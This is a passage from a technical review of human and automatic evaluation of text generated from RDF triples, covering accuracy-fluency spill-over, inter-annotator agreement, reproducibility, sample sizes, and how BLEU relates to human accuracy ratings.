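When workers rated the criteria together on a six-point scale, their agreement was 0.07 for naturalness and 0.93 for informativeness. If we treat these figures as reliabilities, even a perfect relationship between the two criteria would produce a correlation of only about 0.26, so the observed 0.15 is weak evidence either way. The RankME ratings collected separately for each criterion are better evidence. Agreement was 0.42 for naturalness and 0.82 for informativeness, which would allow a correlation of up to about 0.59, but the observed correlation was −0.08.

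The second set-up both separated the tasks and hid the input, so the study can't show which change mattered. Its three systems also showed no significant difference in naturalness under either RankME or plain magnitude estimation. Raters who could separate accuracy from fluency on these texts might not be able to when one system's output is terse and another's is polished.

### Hiding the input from the same raters

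Manning, Wein and Schneider (2020), in *A Human Evaluation of AMR-to-English Generation Systems*, evaluated a much wider range of writing. The input was Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a graph that encodes the meaning of one sentence. Nine people trained in AMR first rated the fluency of a batch of sentences without seeing the graphs. They then rated the same sentences for adequacy with the graphs visible, and ticked boxes if a sentence was incomprehensible, lacked information or added information.

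Fluency and adequacy scores still had a correlation of 0.58, down from 0.68 in a pilot with older and worse systems. Manning and colleagues take this as a sign that raters could judge the two separately. That seems generous, since the raters scored fluency without seeing the graph, although they may have remembered the sentences when they scored adequacy.

Their one largely rule-based system makes the difficulty plain:

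| System | Fluency | Adequacy | Incomprehensible | Missing information | Added information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Konstas (neural) | 78.1 | 81.5 | 10.0% | 34.5% | 12.0% |
| Ribeiro (neural) | 67.1 | 64.4 | 19.5% | 47.0% | 31.5% |
| Manning (mostly rules) | 36.9 | 54.1 | 57.5% | 17.5% | 9.0% |

The Manning system had the lowest adequacy score of the five tested, yet annotators reported the fewest omissions and additions in its output. Its poor fluency could have lowered the adequacy score. The score could also be fair, because an incomprehensible sentence does not convey its meaning even if it contains all the right words. For a graph meaning "thank you for reading", the system wrote "Thank you read". Annotators may also tick "incomprehensible" without looking for missing facts, so the low counts may understate the system's errors.

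### Correlations in WebNLG 2020 and GEM 2024

In WebNLG 2020, the correlations over individual texts were as follows:

| Criteria | English | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Text structure and fluency | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Correctness and relevance | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Correctness and coverage | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Coverage and relevance | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and fluency | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Relevance and fluency | 0.51 | 0.28 |
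| Coverage and fluency | 0.49 | 0.31 |

Raters clearly didn't treat the five questions as one. Scores on the two questions about writing correlate most strongly, and scores on the three about facts correlate more strongly with one another than with fluency. The squared correlation, which is the share of variation two scores have in common, is 64% for text structure and fluency but only 24% for coverage and fluency in English.

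Of the three factual criteria, correctness is the most strongly linked to fluency, perhaps partly because of its definition. Raters judged whether the text "adequately introduces the subject", so a badly placed pronoun could reasonably lower both scores.

The GEM 2024 ratings separated accuracy from fluency less clearly. In Spanish, Sedoc and colleagues found correlations of around 0.7 between the accuracy criteria (no omissions, no additions) and the writing criteria (grammaticality, fluency). The two accuracy scores correlated at 0.89 and the two writing scores at 0.97, so asking about grammaticality and fluency separately added almost no information. Sedoc and colleagues also describe the correlations between human accuracy and writing scores in English as high, and think the quality of the writing probably affects people's accuracy scores in both languages.

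### Why a correlation cannot settle the matter

Accuracy and fluency scores will also correlate if some systems are bad at both. A model that hasn't learned to handle a new category may drop facts and make grammatical errors in the same sentence, and a rater who judged accuracy and fluency separately would still give it low scores on both.

Across all 17 sources of English text in WebNLG 2020, the correlation between average coverage and average fluency is 0.73. Without the four weakest neural systems (ORANGE-NLG, Huawei Noah's Ark Lab, NILC and UPC-POE), it is about zero. Removing the same systems lowers the correlation between correctness and fluency from 0.81 to 0.39. The raters and sliders were the same in both calculations, so most of the apparent link at system level came from which teams entered. The lower Russian correlations fit this explanation, since the Russian systems' average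 fluency scores covered a range of about 8 points, compared with 19 in English.

The Spanish figure of 0.7 has the same weakness. Only three systems took part, and DCU-NLG-Small came last on all four criteria. Its texts averaged 4.71 for no omissions and 5.72 for fluency, while the other two systems averaged about 6 and 6.5. That gap alone would produce a sizeable correlation.

A low correlation between accuracy and fluency ratings doesn't rule out spill-over either. If the most accurate systems in a campaign are the least fluent, the true correlation is negative, and spill-over could raise the measured one to zero. In WebNLG 2020, the rule-based system RALI matched the human references on coverage despite its poor fluency, which at least limits how large the effect could have been.

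### RDFpyrealb and the human-written texts

Two results from GEM 2024 look more like direct evidence of spill-over. RDFpyrealb, Lapalme's rule-based system, ranked higher for accuracy when large language models judged it than when people did. The human-written WebNLG texts, which raters had placed at or near the top in earlier campaigns, scored below several systems. The table shows both results, with scores out of 7 on the only set of inputs for which the organisers had human texts to rate. The LLM scores are averages over four models.

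| Source of text | No omissions: people | LLMs | No additions: people | LLMs | Fluency: people | LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCU-ADAPT-modPB | 5.42 | 6.14 | 5.82 | 6.95 | 6.29 | 6.99 |
| DCU-NLG-PBN | 5.49 | 6.58 | 5.56 | 6.88 | 6.04 | 6.96 |
| SaarLST | 5.79 | 6.86 | 5.61 | 6.83 | 5.98 | 6.94 |
| DipInfo-UniTo | 5.45 | 6.51 | 5.59 | 6.88 | 5.89 | 6.92 |
| OSU CompLing | 4.99 | 6.32 | 4.85 | 6.68 | 5.61 | 6.86 |
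| DCU-NLG-Small | 4.88 | 6.01 | 4.85 | 6.42 | 5.50 | 6.80 |
| **Human-written texts** | 5.14 | 6.67 | 5.05 | 6.67 | 5.41 | 6.75 |
| RDFpyrealb | 5.74 | 6.86 | 5.41 | 6.86 | 4.69 | 6.10 |

On these familiar DBpedia inputs, people and LLMs nearly agreed about RDFpyrealb's omissions. Both put it in the top group on omissions, even though they gave it the lowest fluency score. People rated the most fluent system, DCU-ADAPT-modPB, which used GPT-4, significantly worse on omissions. Even if fluency influenced the omission ratings, it didn't stop raters from scoring a clumsy system highly for completeness.

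The disagreement is larger on the Wikidata inputs, where people gave RDFpyrealb 5.42 for no omissions and DipInfo-UniTo 5.69, while the LLMs gave them 6.74 and 6.60, reversing the order. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that people are more influenced by how natural a text sounds. Like the human raters, the LLMs ranked RDFpyrealb last for grammar and fluency, but the clumsy writing did not lower the accuracy scores they gave it. In general, the LLMs' accuracy and writing scores were only weakly correlated. They had the same instructions as the human raters, including one to ignore the triples when judging grammar and fluency.

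The LLMs may look like the more disciplined raters here only because they were more lenient. They very often gave the maximum score of 7, which limits how strongly their scores can correlate with anything else. Some clumsy sentences also deserve lower marks for accuracy. In the sample text that the organisers printed with the LLMs' instructions, the triple recording that Marcus Aurelius held the position of Roman emperor becomes "He plays in Roman emperor". Another triple makes him a student of Alexander of Cotiaeum, but the text says he "supervised" Alexander. The first mistake is as much one of meaning as of style, and the second reverses the relation. If rules produce such errors more often on unfamiliar relations, people were right to mark RDFpyrealb down on Wikidata, and the LLMs missed errors.

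The human-written texts scored poorly for both fluency and accuracy, but this is weaker evidence of spill-over than it seems. RDFpyrealb scored much lower than they did for fluency, yet higher on both accuracy criteria. If dull or awkward writing lowered accuracy scores, RDFpyrealb's should have been lower than theirs.

The organisers suggest that raters' standards shifted, which could explain why the human texts did well in 2020 but looked worse in 2024. It doesn't easily explain why they scored below RDFpyrealb, which was rated in the same campaign. Some human texts may really omit facts, since their writers weren't perfect. People also paraphrase more freely than templates do. A rater checking a list of triples can match RDFpyrealb's literal wording at once, but has to think about whether a looser phrase covers the same fact. The LLMs ranked the human texts third for omissions, which would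 fit either human raters having trouble with paraphrases or the LLMs being lenient.

DCU-NLG-Small paraphrases the output of RDFpyrealb, a rule-based system, and comparing the two probably gives the best evidence in GEM that raters can keep accuracy and fluency apart. Over all the English data, people scored DCU-NLG-Small about half a point higher for fluency but more than a point lower for omissions, so they noticed that the smoother text had lost facts.

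### Varying fluency while the facts stay the same

To measure spill-over directly, researchers would need texts that differ in fluency and express exactly the same facts. The simplest design has four versions of each text:

| | Correct year | Wrong year |
|---|---|---|
| **Fluent** | Alan Bean was born in Wheeler, Texas, in 1932. | Alan Bean was born in Wheeler, Texas, in 1942. |
| **Clumsy** | Alan Bean he born Wheeler, Texas, and year 1932. | Alan Bean he born Wheeler, Texas, and year 1942. |

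Each rater would see only one of the four texts, along with the triples, and say whether it contained a factual error. The left-hand column measures how often raters report an error in an accurate text because it is clumsy, and the right-hand column measures how often they miss an error because the text is fluent.

Both columns are necessary, because raters may simply be readier to report errors in bad writing. Suppose they report an error in 5% of the fluent accurate texts and 20% of the clumsy accurate ones, and catch 60% of the wrong years in fluent texts and 80% in clumsy ones. It looks as if clumsy writing makes people check more carefully. Psychologists separate these possibilities with a measure called d′, which converts both percentages to positions on a normal curve and subtracts one from the other:

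d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of false alarms)

With these invented figures, d′ is 1.9 for fluent texts and 1.7 for clumsy ones. The raters reported more errors in the clumsy texts but were no better at telling correct from incorrect content in them.

The hard part is writing clumsy versions that don't change the meaning. A sentence like "He plays in Roman emperor" would be useless because it doesn't preserve the meaning. Experts would have to confirm that each pair of texts expressed the same triples. The same design could also settle what RankME left open. To do this, researchers would have some raters answer all the questions together and others answer them in separate tasks, and would independently vary whether fluency raters saw the triples.

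No study of text generated from triples appears to have done this. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, came fairly close with answers to general questions. They had GPT-4 write correct answers, answers with factual errors, and factually correct answers in the English of a language learner, then edited them by hand. Crowdworkers and a smaller group of experts chose between pairs of answers, and the researchers turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players:

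| Answer (about 100 words) | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, well written | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, with spelling errors | 1041 | 1138 |
| Correct, with grammatical errors | 1015 | 1108 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 |

A difference of d points means that the higher-rated answer should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the time, counting a tie as half a win. By that formula, crowdworkers would prefer the answer with major factual errors to the ungrammatical one 51% of the time, so they had almost no preference. Experts would choose the ungrammatical but correct answer 78% of the time. When Wu and Aji asked for separate judgements of accuracy, helpfulness and language, the crowdworkers did not improve significantly. But these raters had no source to check against, so they may have missed the errors because they didn't know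 the answers. That explanation applies less to a rater with two triples on the screen.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied tone instead of fluency. They used hidden instructions to make language models sound either authoritative or unsure while summarising news articles, describing products and explaining how to do things. Crowdworkers then marked errors, including "inconsistency", which meant misrepresenting information in the request and is close to unfaithfulness. In a sample that the researchers also labelled, the crowdworkers found fewer of these errors than the researchers did, and the shortfall was largest for assertive texts. The hesitant answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims, so the facts weren't constant and the result depends on the researchers' labels being right.

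Hosking and colleagues also ran a neater test by showing some answers beside unrelated requests. Crowdworkers rightly marked these answers down for relevance and inconsistency, but they also reported more contradictions within the answers, which can't depend on the request. Researchers could similarly pair a well-written text about Alan Bean with triples about somebody else. If raters separate accuracy from fluency, the accuracy score should fall sharply while the fluency score stays the same. This test wouldn't require anyone to write clumsy sentences, but it would only show whether accuracy affects fluency scores, not the reverse.

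## How consistent human judgements are

If two people check the same text against the same triples and reach different verdicts, either one of them has made a mistake or the instructions don't determine the answer. Researchers measure how often this happens by giving some texts to several people and calculating inter-annotator agreement. Others have repeated whole evaluations with new raters to see whether the systems rank in the same order.

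### Correcting for chance

The simplest measure of consistency is the share of items on which two annotators give the same answer. This share can be misleadingly high when one answer is much more common than the other. For example, two annotators who accepted every triple without reading anything would agree on every item.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

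κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two annotators would agree if each gave answers at random but kept their overall rate of each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Suppose two annotators check whether a set of texts expresses each of 100 triples correctly. Each flags five triples as wrong, and only one triple is on both lists:

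| | B says wrong | B says correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A says wrong** | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| **A says correct** | 4 | 91 | 95 |
| **Total** | 5 | 95 | 100 |

They agree on 92 triples, so observed agreement is 0.92. By chance, they would both say "wrong" 0.05 × 0.05 of the time and both say "correct" 0.95 × 0.95 of the time, which adds up to 0.905. Therefore:

κ = (0.92 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) = 0.015 ÷ 0.095 ≈ 0.16

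Almost all of the 0.92 agreement comes from triples that neither annotator flagged. Each annotator flagged five triples, and they agreed on only one, so the kappa of 0.16 is more informative for anyone who wants to know which triples are wrong. With so few flags, though, kappa is sensitive to small changes. It would have been 0.37 if they had agreed on two flagged triples and 0.58 if they had agreed on three.

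Kappa can be lower when errors are rare, as in the output of a better data-to-text system, even if the annotators are equally skilled. For example, two annotators who each catch 90% of errors and wrongly flag 5% of correct triples, independently of each other, have an expected kappa of 0.72 if half the triples are wrong. If only 5% are wrong, their expected kappa is 0.41, because about half of each annotator's flags are then false alarms and the two rarely flag the same correct triple.

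Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators. It compares the share of annotator pairs that agree on each item with the agreement expected by chance, estimated from how often the whole group gives each answer. Different people can judge different items, as crowdworkers usually do, as long as every item has the same number of judgements.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

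α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha allows the number of ratings to vary from item to item, and researchers can choose how much each kind of disagreement counts. On a numerical scale they usually square the difference, so a 6 against a 7 counts as 1, while a 1 against a 7 counts as 36. Fleiss' kappa treats both disagreements the same.

### Agreement on texts generated from triples

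Published figures range from almost nothing to very high:

| Study | Judges | What they judged | Statistic | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axelsson and Skantze | 3 crowdworkers per text | Each triple: present, absent or hallucinated | Fleiss' kappa | About 0.016 |
| Sedoc and colleagues, English | 18 crowdworkers | Whole text, 1 to 7 | Krippendorff's alpha | No omissions 0.64, no additions 0.67, grammaticality 0.47, fluency 0.43 |
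| Sedoc and colleagues, Spanish | 7 crowdworkers | Whole text, 1 to 7 | Krippendorff's alpha | No omissions 0.84, no additions 0.85, grammaticality 0.72, fluency 0.72 |
| Wang and colleagues | 2 experts | Number of errors of each type | Corrected for chance | Factual errors 0.74, hallucination errors 0.69, information misses 0.85 |

The first figure is low partly because errors were rare. Axelsson and Skantze labelled only about 4% of the triples as missing or wrong. But the two skilled annotators imagined above would still reach a kappa of about 0.37 at that rate, so rarity doesn't fully explain it. Under the same assumptions, a kappa of 0.016 is roughly what to expect from workers who catch 30% of errors and wrongly flag 10% of correct triples. Other combinations would produce it too, but with any of them the labels would be of little use for locating errors.

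The work was demanding for 20 cents a text, and the 34 workers did an average of only 18.5 texts each, so many had little practice. Axelsson and Skantze found that crowdworkers' labels got even worse as graphs grew beyond five to ten triples, and they recommend professional annotators.

The workers in the 2024 GEM task agreed far more, but they scored each text as a whole, without saying which triple was at fault. If one rater thinks a text leaves out Alan Bean's birthplace and another thinks it leaves out his birth year, both may give it a 5 on the "no omissions" criterion. Their scores would agree perfectly, but they would disagree on two triples if they had to label each one. Alpha also gives less weight to small disagreements, such as a 5 and a 6, than to large ones.

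The texts also differed. GEM's systems ranged from very good to fairly poor, which gave raters obvious differences to agree about, whereas ChatGPT's output in the earlier study was mostly correct. GEM's workers had also passed a training task and then a check on how well they agreed with others. The table therefore doesn't show that a seven-point scale is forty times as reliable as labelling triples.

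Comparing English with Spanish is safer because the scale and criteria were the same, but the raters and systems differed. Sedoc and colleagues required Spanish raters to know both languages and suggest that they may have been better annotators. They also suggest that the Spanish ratings may have been uniform because only three systems took part, or because the workers used large language models to do the rating, in which case some of the agreement would be between outputs of the same model.

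In both languages, people agreed more about accuracy than about grammar or fluency. Workers in a study by Novikova and colleagues had shown the same pattern when judging restaurant descriptions. This makes sense if accuracy has a right answer that a careful reader can find and fluency is partly a matter of taste.

Agreement between raters in GEM did not differ significantly between subsets of the data. Raters were apparently no less consistent when the facts were false or invented, but they could still have shared a bias against such texts, which agreement statistics can't detect.

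### Screening raters

Researchers often remove raters who disagree with the rest. In GEM, the organisers gave no further work to anyone whose average Cohen's kappa was below 0.5 on a shared set of texts. This is a sensible way to find people who click at random, but it also selects raters for agreement. If the published alphas leave out the removed raters, they are bound to be higher than the alphas for the original group.

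A filter like this can make the ratings less accurate. Suppose ten people rate "Alan Bean, whom NASA selected in 1963, was born in Wheeler, Texas, in 1932" against the two triples about his birth. Seven know that NASA did select him in 1963 and give the text full marks for adding nothing. Three notice that the date isn't in the triples and mark the text down. If this happens on other texts too, the organisers will drop the three who followed the instructions, and agreement among the remaining seven will be almost perfect. Sedoc and colleagues themselves warn that high agreement doesn't mean the raters are right.

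Testing people on items with known answers avoids this problem, as long as the answers are correct. For the English ratings in WebNLG 2020, Castro Ferreira and colleagues admitted only workers with more than 5,000 completed tasks and an approval rate of at least 95%. Each worker then took a qualification test, rating two texts that were each paired with triples. The test included some texts that were good on every criterion, some that failed on only one, and some with many flaws. To pass, a worker had to rate both texts as expected, or one as expected and the other only slightly differently.

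That did not keep out 21 bad annotators, who supplied about a quarter of the English data. They were unusually active and often finished a text in 10 to 20 seconds, hardly long enough to read several triples and set five sliders. The organisers collected new ratings for about 20% of the data and discarded the other 5%. In the Russian campaign, four bad annotators out of 37 supplied about 5% of the ratings, and the organisers replaced those ratings too.

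A qualification test can show that workers are able to do the task, but not that they will keep doing it properly when paid by the item. The organisers had capped the number of texts per worker at around 150, which limited the damage any one worker could do. Without the later checks, random ratings could still have considerably narrowed the differences between systems. If a quarter of ratings were random and averaged 50, a system that deserved 95 would score about 84 and one that deserved 80 about 73, shrinking the gap from 15 points to 11.

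### Repeating whole evaluations

Agreement among raters within a study can't show whether another team would get the same result, because the raters share the same instructions, interface and method of recruitment. In the ReproHum project, laboratories around the world test this by repeating published human evaluations. The ReproNLP shared tasks bring together their results and those of other teams. Reproducibility matters more now that researchers use human ratings to test LLM judges, a use that *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) describes as increasingly common.

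Even setting up a repeat of a human evaluation can be difficult. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) cites an estimate that only about 5% of human evaluations can be repeated from public information alone, so ReproHum asks the original researchers for details. *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) reports that the organisers first tried to resolve every uncertainty about the original procedure, but found this infeasible. They now think a sound evaluation should be robust to minor differences. *Some lessons learned reproducing human evaluation of a data-to-text system* describes the adaptations one ReproHum team had to make when repeating a count of supported and contradicting facts in sports summaries.

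Belz and Thomson compare the original and repeated scores with a measure called CV*, a coefficient of variation adjusted for small samples. For two scores it works out at about:

CV* = 199 × difference between the scores ÷ their sum

They first shift rating-scale scores so that the lowest possible score is 0. They regard a CV* of up to about 10 as good and anything above about 30 as poor. They also count how many pairs of systems finish in the same order in the repeat as in the original. If there were no ties, a repeat with random results would match the original on about half of the pairs.

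Two of the ReproHum experiments in the 2024 round concerned data-to-text systems. One of them, Mahamood's *ReproHum #0124-03* (2024), repeated a clarity rating from a 2018 study led by Castro Ferreira. That study used WebNLG data, and its systems chose how to refer to each entity, for example by name or with a pronoun. In each study, 60 people rated texts from six sources, 24 from each, on a seven-point scale. The average ratings ran from 4.90 to 5.42 in the original and from 4.69 to 5.22 in the repeat, with a mean CV* of 3.44. Of the 15 pairs of sources, 12 kept their order.

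The other experiment repeated part of a 2022 study by Kasner and Dušek, who had counted unnecessary repetitions in 100 texts from each of six versions of a system. Two new annotators counted again:

| Stages in the system | "Full" version: first count | "Full" version: repeat | "Filtered" version: first count | "Filtered" version: repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 79 | 156 | 41 | 84 |
| Two | 1 | 11 | 0 | 10 |
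| Three | 0 | 13 | 0 | 9 |

The new annotators found 283 repetitions where the original ones had found 121, and the mean CV* was 149.72, which indicates extremely poor agreement. But the formula overstates the disagreement, because any pair of counts that includes a zero scores 199, whether the other count is 1 or 100. Both teams found far more repetitions in the output of the one-stage versions than in that of the others. The repeat confirmed 11 of the 15 pairwise comparisons between versions, and the four it didn't confirm were all between versions that originally had one repetition or none.

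Neither experiment measured faithfulness, so the two are only a rough guide to how repeatable a count of contradictions would be. Belz and Thomson observe that harder judgements, with error counts as the extreme case, tend to be less reproducible than simple ones such as clarity and fluency. Checking every triple is surely one of the harder judgements. A new team might find twice as many errors, but would probably still agree about which of two very different systems made more.

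Results were mixed for other tasks in the same round that included questions about content. Two laboratories repeated a rating of how well paraphrases preserved meaning, with 450 judgements per system, and both confirmed the original order of all six pairs of systems. Two other laboratories repeated a ranking of how well fact-checking explanations covered the main points. The original ranking had used three raters and about 13 texts per system. One laboratory confirmed all three pairs and the other only one, although the original scores may have contained a mistake. For the informativeness of meeting summaries, with ten texts per system, one laboratory confirmed 18 of 21 pairs and the other 12, which is little better than chance.

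Using the same annotators reduces variation but doesn't remove it. *The Accuracy Evaluation Shared Task as a Retrospective Reproduction Study* (Thomson and Reiter) compares three stages of error marking on basketball reports. At each stage, the same three people marked texts from the same three systems. The average number of errors per text stayed consistent, but the figures for individual systems and types of error varied more. In *Two Reproductions of a Human-Assessed Comparative Evaluation* (Huidrom, Dušek and colleagues, 2022), both the original evaluators and two new ones repeated an assessment of a program that detects errors in data-to-text output. How well the results held up depended on the type of result, the data and the labelling task.

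GEM's raters agreed less about fluency than about accuracy, yet fluency tends to be among the more reproducible criteria. This is possible because people can disagree about individual sentences while their average scores for whole systems stay steady. Belz and Thomson question whether inter-annotator agreement is the right test of an experiment's quality, and suggest that repeating trials might be a better one. That seems right for comparing systems, but anyone using human labels to locate errors in particular texts still needs the annotators to agree.

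### How many texts and raters

Even consistent raters can't separate two similar systems on a small sample. In GEM, RDFpyrealb and DCU-NLG-PBN scored 5.74 and 5.49 for no omissions on the 180 factual DBpedia inputs, and the difference of 0.25 was not significant. Over all six English data sets, with 1,080 texts per system, the difference was only 0.14, but it was significant. The smallest detectable difference shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of texts, so six times as many texts make it about 2.4 times smaller.

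Many studies have far fewer than 180. In *Triples-to-Text Generation with Reinforcement Learning Based Graph-augmented Structural Neural Networks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2021) had three people rate 50 texts from each of three models, plus 50 reference texts, on a five-point scale. For faithfulness, the models averaged 4.27, 4.44 and 4.57, and the references 4.65. They conclude that their full model, which scored 4.57, produces more faithful text, but they report neither agreement between the raters nor a significance test. If scores for individual texts had a standard deviation of 0.8, the margin of error on a difference between two models would be about 0.3. The full model's lead of 0.13 over the second-best model could easily be due to chance. Even its lead of 0.30 over the weakest would be doubtful, unless all the models had the same inputs, which would make the comparison more precise.

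Detecting rare errors requires even larger samples. Someone who finds no contradictions in 100 texts can't rule out a true rate of 3%. If one system makes errors in 5% of its texts and another in 2%, researchers would need nearly 600 texts from each for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. WebNLG used 178 inputs in 2020 and 100 in 2023, so its evaluations could miss a difference that large between the best systems.

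With a fixed budget, it usually pays to rate more texts and not to collect more ratings of each one. The uncertainty in a system's average has two sources:

variance of the average = (variance between texts ÷ number of texts) + (variance between ratings of the same text ÷ total number of ratings)

If the variance between texts and the variance between ratings of the same text are both 1, the mean score has a variance of 0.0133 when 100 texts get three ratings each, and 0.0067 when 300 texts get one each. But agreement between raters can't be calculated if each text has only one rater. As a compromise, GEM had at least two people rate every text and all 18 English raters score a shared set of 80 texts.

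The formula also assumes that raters are interchangeable, which is a poor assumption when there are only three. If one of them treats every reasonable inference as an unsupported addition, that rater will keep marking down systems that make such inferences, and sampling more texts won't correct the bias. More raters would dilute the effect, and clearer instructions might prevent it. In the 2024 ReproNLP results, evaluations with more raters tended to be more reproducible, but the 60 raters in the clarity study also had one of the easier questions to answer, so it is hard to tell how much the number of raters helped.

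## Word-overlap scores compared with human accuracy ratings

Human evaluation is hard to repeat because raters disagree. An overlap program always gives the same score for the same text and references, and it costs almost nothing to run. But the score is a useful guide to faithfulness only if it falls when a text drops, changes or invents a fact. Researchers have tested this by comparing overlap scores with human accuracy ratings of the same texts.

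### How BLEU works

BLEU, which came from machine translation, measures how many of the word sequences in an output also occur in a reference:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the output that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the share of two-word sequences, and so on up to four words. A sequence can count only as many times as it occurs in the reference. BP is a brevity penalty, which stops very short outputs from getting high scores. It equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r is the reference length and c is the output length.

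Suppose the reference is "Alan Bean was born in Wheeler Texas in 1932" (commas omitted for simplicity). If a system writes the same sentence with 1923 instead of 1932, eight of its nine words match, so p₁ is 8/9. Seven of its eight two-word sequences match, all except "in 1923", so p₂ is 7/8.

Suppose a system writes "Wheeler Texas is the birthplace of Alan Bean who was born in 1932". This is correct and complete, but only 8 of its 13 words and 5 of its 12 two-word sequences match the reference ("Wheeler Texas", "Alan Bean", "was born", "born in" and "in 1932"). The table continues the calculation and includes examples of an omission and an unsupported addition.

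| Output | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Bean was born in Wheeler Texas in 1923 | 8/9 | 7/8 | 6/7 | 5/6 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Alan Bean was born in Wheeler Texas | 7/7 | 6/6 | 5/5 | 4/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Alan Bean whom NASA selected in 1963 was born in Wheeler Texas in 1932 | 9/14 | 7/13 | 5/12 | 4/11 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Wheeler Texas is the birthplace of Alan Bean who was born in 1932 | 8/13 | 5/12 | 1/11 | 0/10 | 1 | 0 |

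The only false sentence has the highest score, and the only faithful one scores zero.

That zero makes BLEU look a little worse than it is in normal use. Researchers normally add up the matches over a whole test set before calculating the shares, so one sentence without a four-word match barely affects the score. When they need a score for a single sentence, they usually replace zeros with small positive values. Extra references also help. If the paraphrase about Bean's birthplace were a second reference, it would score 1, but the sentence with 1923 would still score 0.86 because neither reference contains that year.

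Other overlap scores also measure how closely the output resembles a reference text, without checking it against the triples. METEOR matches word stems and synonyms as well as exact words, and gives more weight to how much of the reference the output covers. chrF++ compares short sequences of characters as well as words. NIST is a version of BLEU that gives more weight to rare word sequences. TER counts the edits needed to turn the output into a reference, so a lower score is better.

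### Weather forecasts: clear or accurate?

An early test used weather forecasts for offshore oil rigs. In *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics* (2009), Reiter and Belz compared human forecasts with the output of six systems. Fourteen experienced forecast readers saw the numerical weather data and rated the texts for clarity and accuracy on separate seven-point scales. Three meteorologists wrote the reference texts.

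| Source of text | Accuracy | Clarity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SumTime | 5.07 | 5.04 | 0.187 |
| Template | 4.46 | 4.04 | 0.106 |
| pCRU-greedy | 4.32 | 4.79 | 0.244 |
| Human forecasts | 4.11 | 4.50 | 0.227 |
| SumTime-Hybrid | 3.96 | 4.61 | 0.281 |
| pCRU-roulette | 3.89 | 4.54 | 0.221 |
| pCRU-random | 3.79 | 3.64 | 0.162 |

BLEU had a correlation of 0.58 with readers' ratings of clarity and −0.28 with their ratings of accuracy. The other four automatic scores also correlated negatively with accuracy. Readers' ratings showed four significant differences in accuracy between systems, all in favour of SumTime, and BLEU ranked the systems in the same order for only one of them. It matched the readers' order for all three significant differences in clarity.

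The negative figure comes mostly from SumTime and Template, which selected the wind changes to mention. The other systems received content that a human forecaster had already selected. Readers gave SumTime and Template the highest accuracy ratings, but the two systems' texts had less in common with what the meteorologists wrote. Among the five sources that expressed the same content, BLEU's correlation was 0.50 with accuracy and 0.86 with clarity. WebNLG is closer to this second comparison, because its systems have to express every triple. But a correlation of 0.50 over five points could easily be due to chance.

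Reiter and Belz also discuss a 2005 paraphrasing study by Stent, Marge and Singhai that found roughly the opposite, with overlap scores tracking adequacy but not fluency. The study's only reference text was the original sentence. A paraphrase that changed very little would have scored well for overlap and probably kept the meaning, so the scores may only have measured how little each system changed the sentence.

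Word-overlap scores also depend on how the references were made. In an earlier experiment by Reiter and Belz, the meteorologists made the references by rewriting the human forecasts. The human forecasts then had a BLEU score of 0.95, far above that of any system, although expert readers ranked them third.

### Individual texts and whole systems

The weather study compared average scores for whole systems. Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017), in *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, also compared scores for individual texts. They took 2,460 restaurant and hotel descriptions from three systems trained on data and had three crowdworkers rate each one for informativeness, naturalness and quality. They compared these ratings with 21 automatic measures, including overlap scores and simple counts such as sentence length.

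No measure correlated even moderately with the human ratings. For informativeness, the rating criterion closest to accuracy, the best overlap score for each system and data set had a correlation between 0.09 and 0.30. Sentence length did slightly better than any overlap score in one case, at 0.33. The researchers also tested how often the measures correctly predicted which of two outputs for the same input people had rated higher, or whether the two had tied. The measures were correct 31% to 50% of the time, depending on the data, compared with 25% to 45% for random scores.

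The measures correlated better with human ratings on bad texts. Correlations were between 0.3 and 0.5 for outputs with an informativeness rating of 2 or less out of 6, but barely reached 0.2 for the rest. A text like "i but i but i but i" has almost nothing in common with any reference, so any overlap score for it will be low. But low ratings made up at most 7% of the data, and most of the outputs that a developer would want to compare were good or nearly good.

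Shimorina found a much stronger link between automatic scores and human ratings in the 2017 WebNLG data. Across individual texts, METEOR's correlation with semantic adequacy was 0.73, and the other correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.59. All were significant. Across the nine systems' average scores, only METEOR's correlation with adequacy was significant. This seems to reverse the usual finding in machine translation, where overlap scores correlate better with human ratings for whole systems than for sentences.

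The contrast is partly due to sample size. With about 2,000 texts, a correlation of 0.05 is significant, but with nine systems it has to be about 0.7. A system-level correlation can therefore be insignificant even when it is larger than a significant sentence-level one. Shimorina makes a similar point but still considers sentence-level correlation more relevant because it is better for analysing errors.

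Shimorina's correlation of 0.73 is much higher than the figures of Novikova and colleagues, probably because Shimorina pooled texts from nine systems of very different quality. As with accuracy and fluency ratings, differences between good and bad systems can produce a correlation in pooled texts even if the score can't distinguish between two texts by the same system. Novikova and colleagues calculated correlations separately for each system and data set, which removes this effect. Their figures are therefore a better guide to whether an overlap score can identify the unfaithful texts in one system's output.

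### The 2020 and 2024 shared tasks

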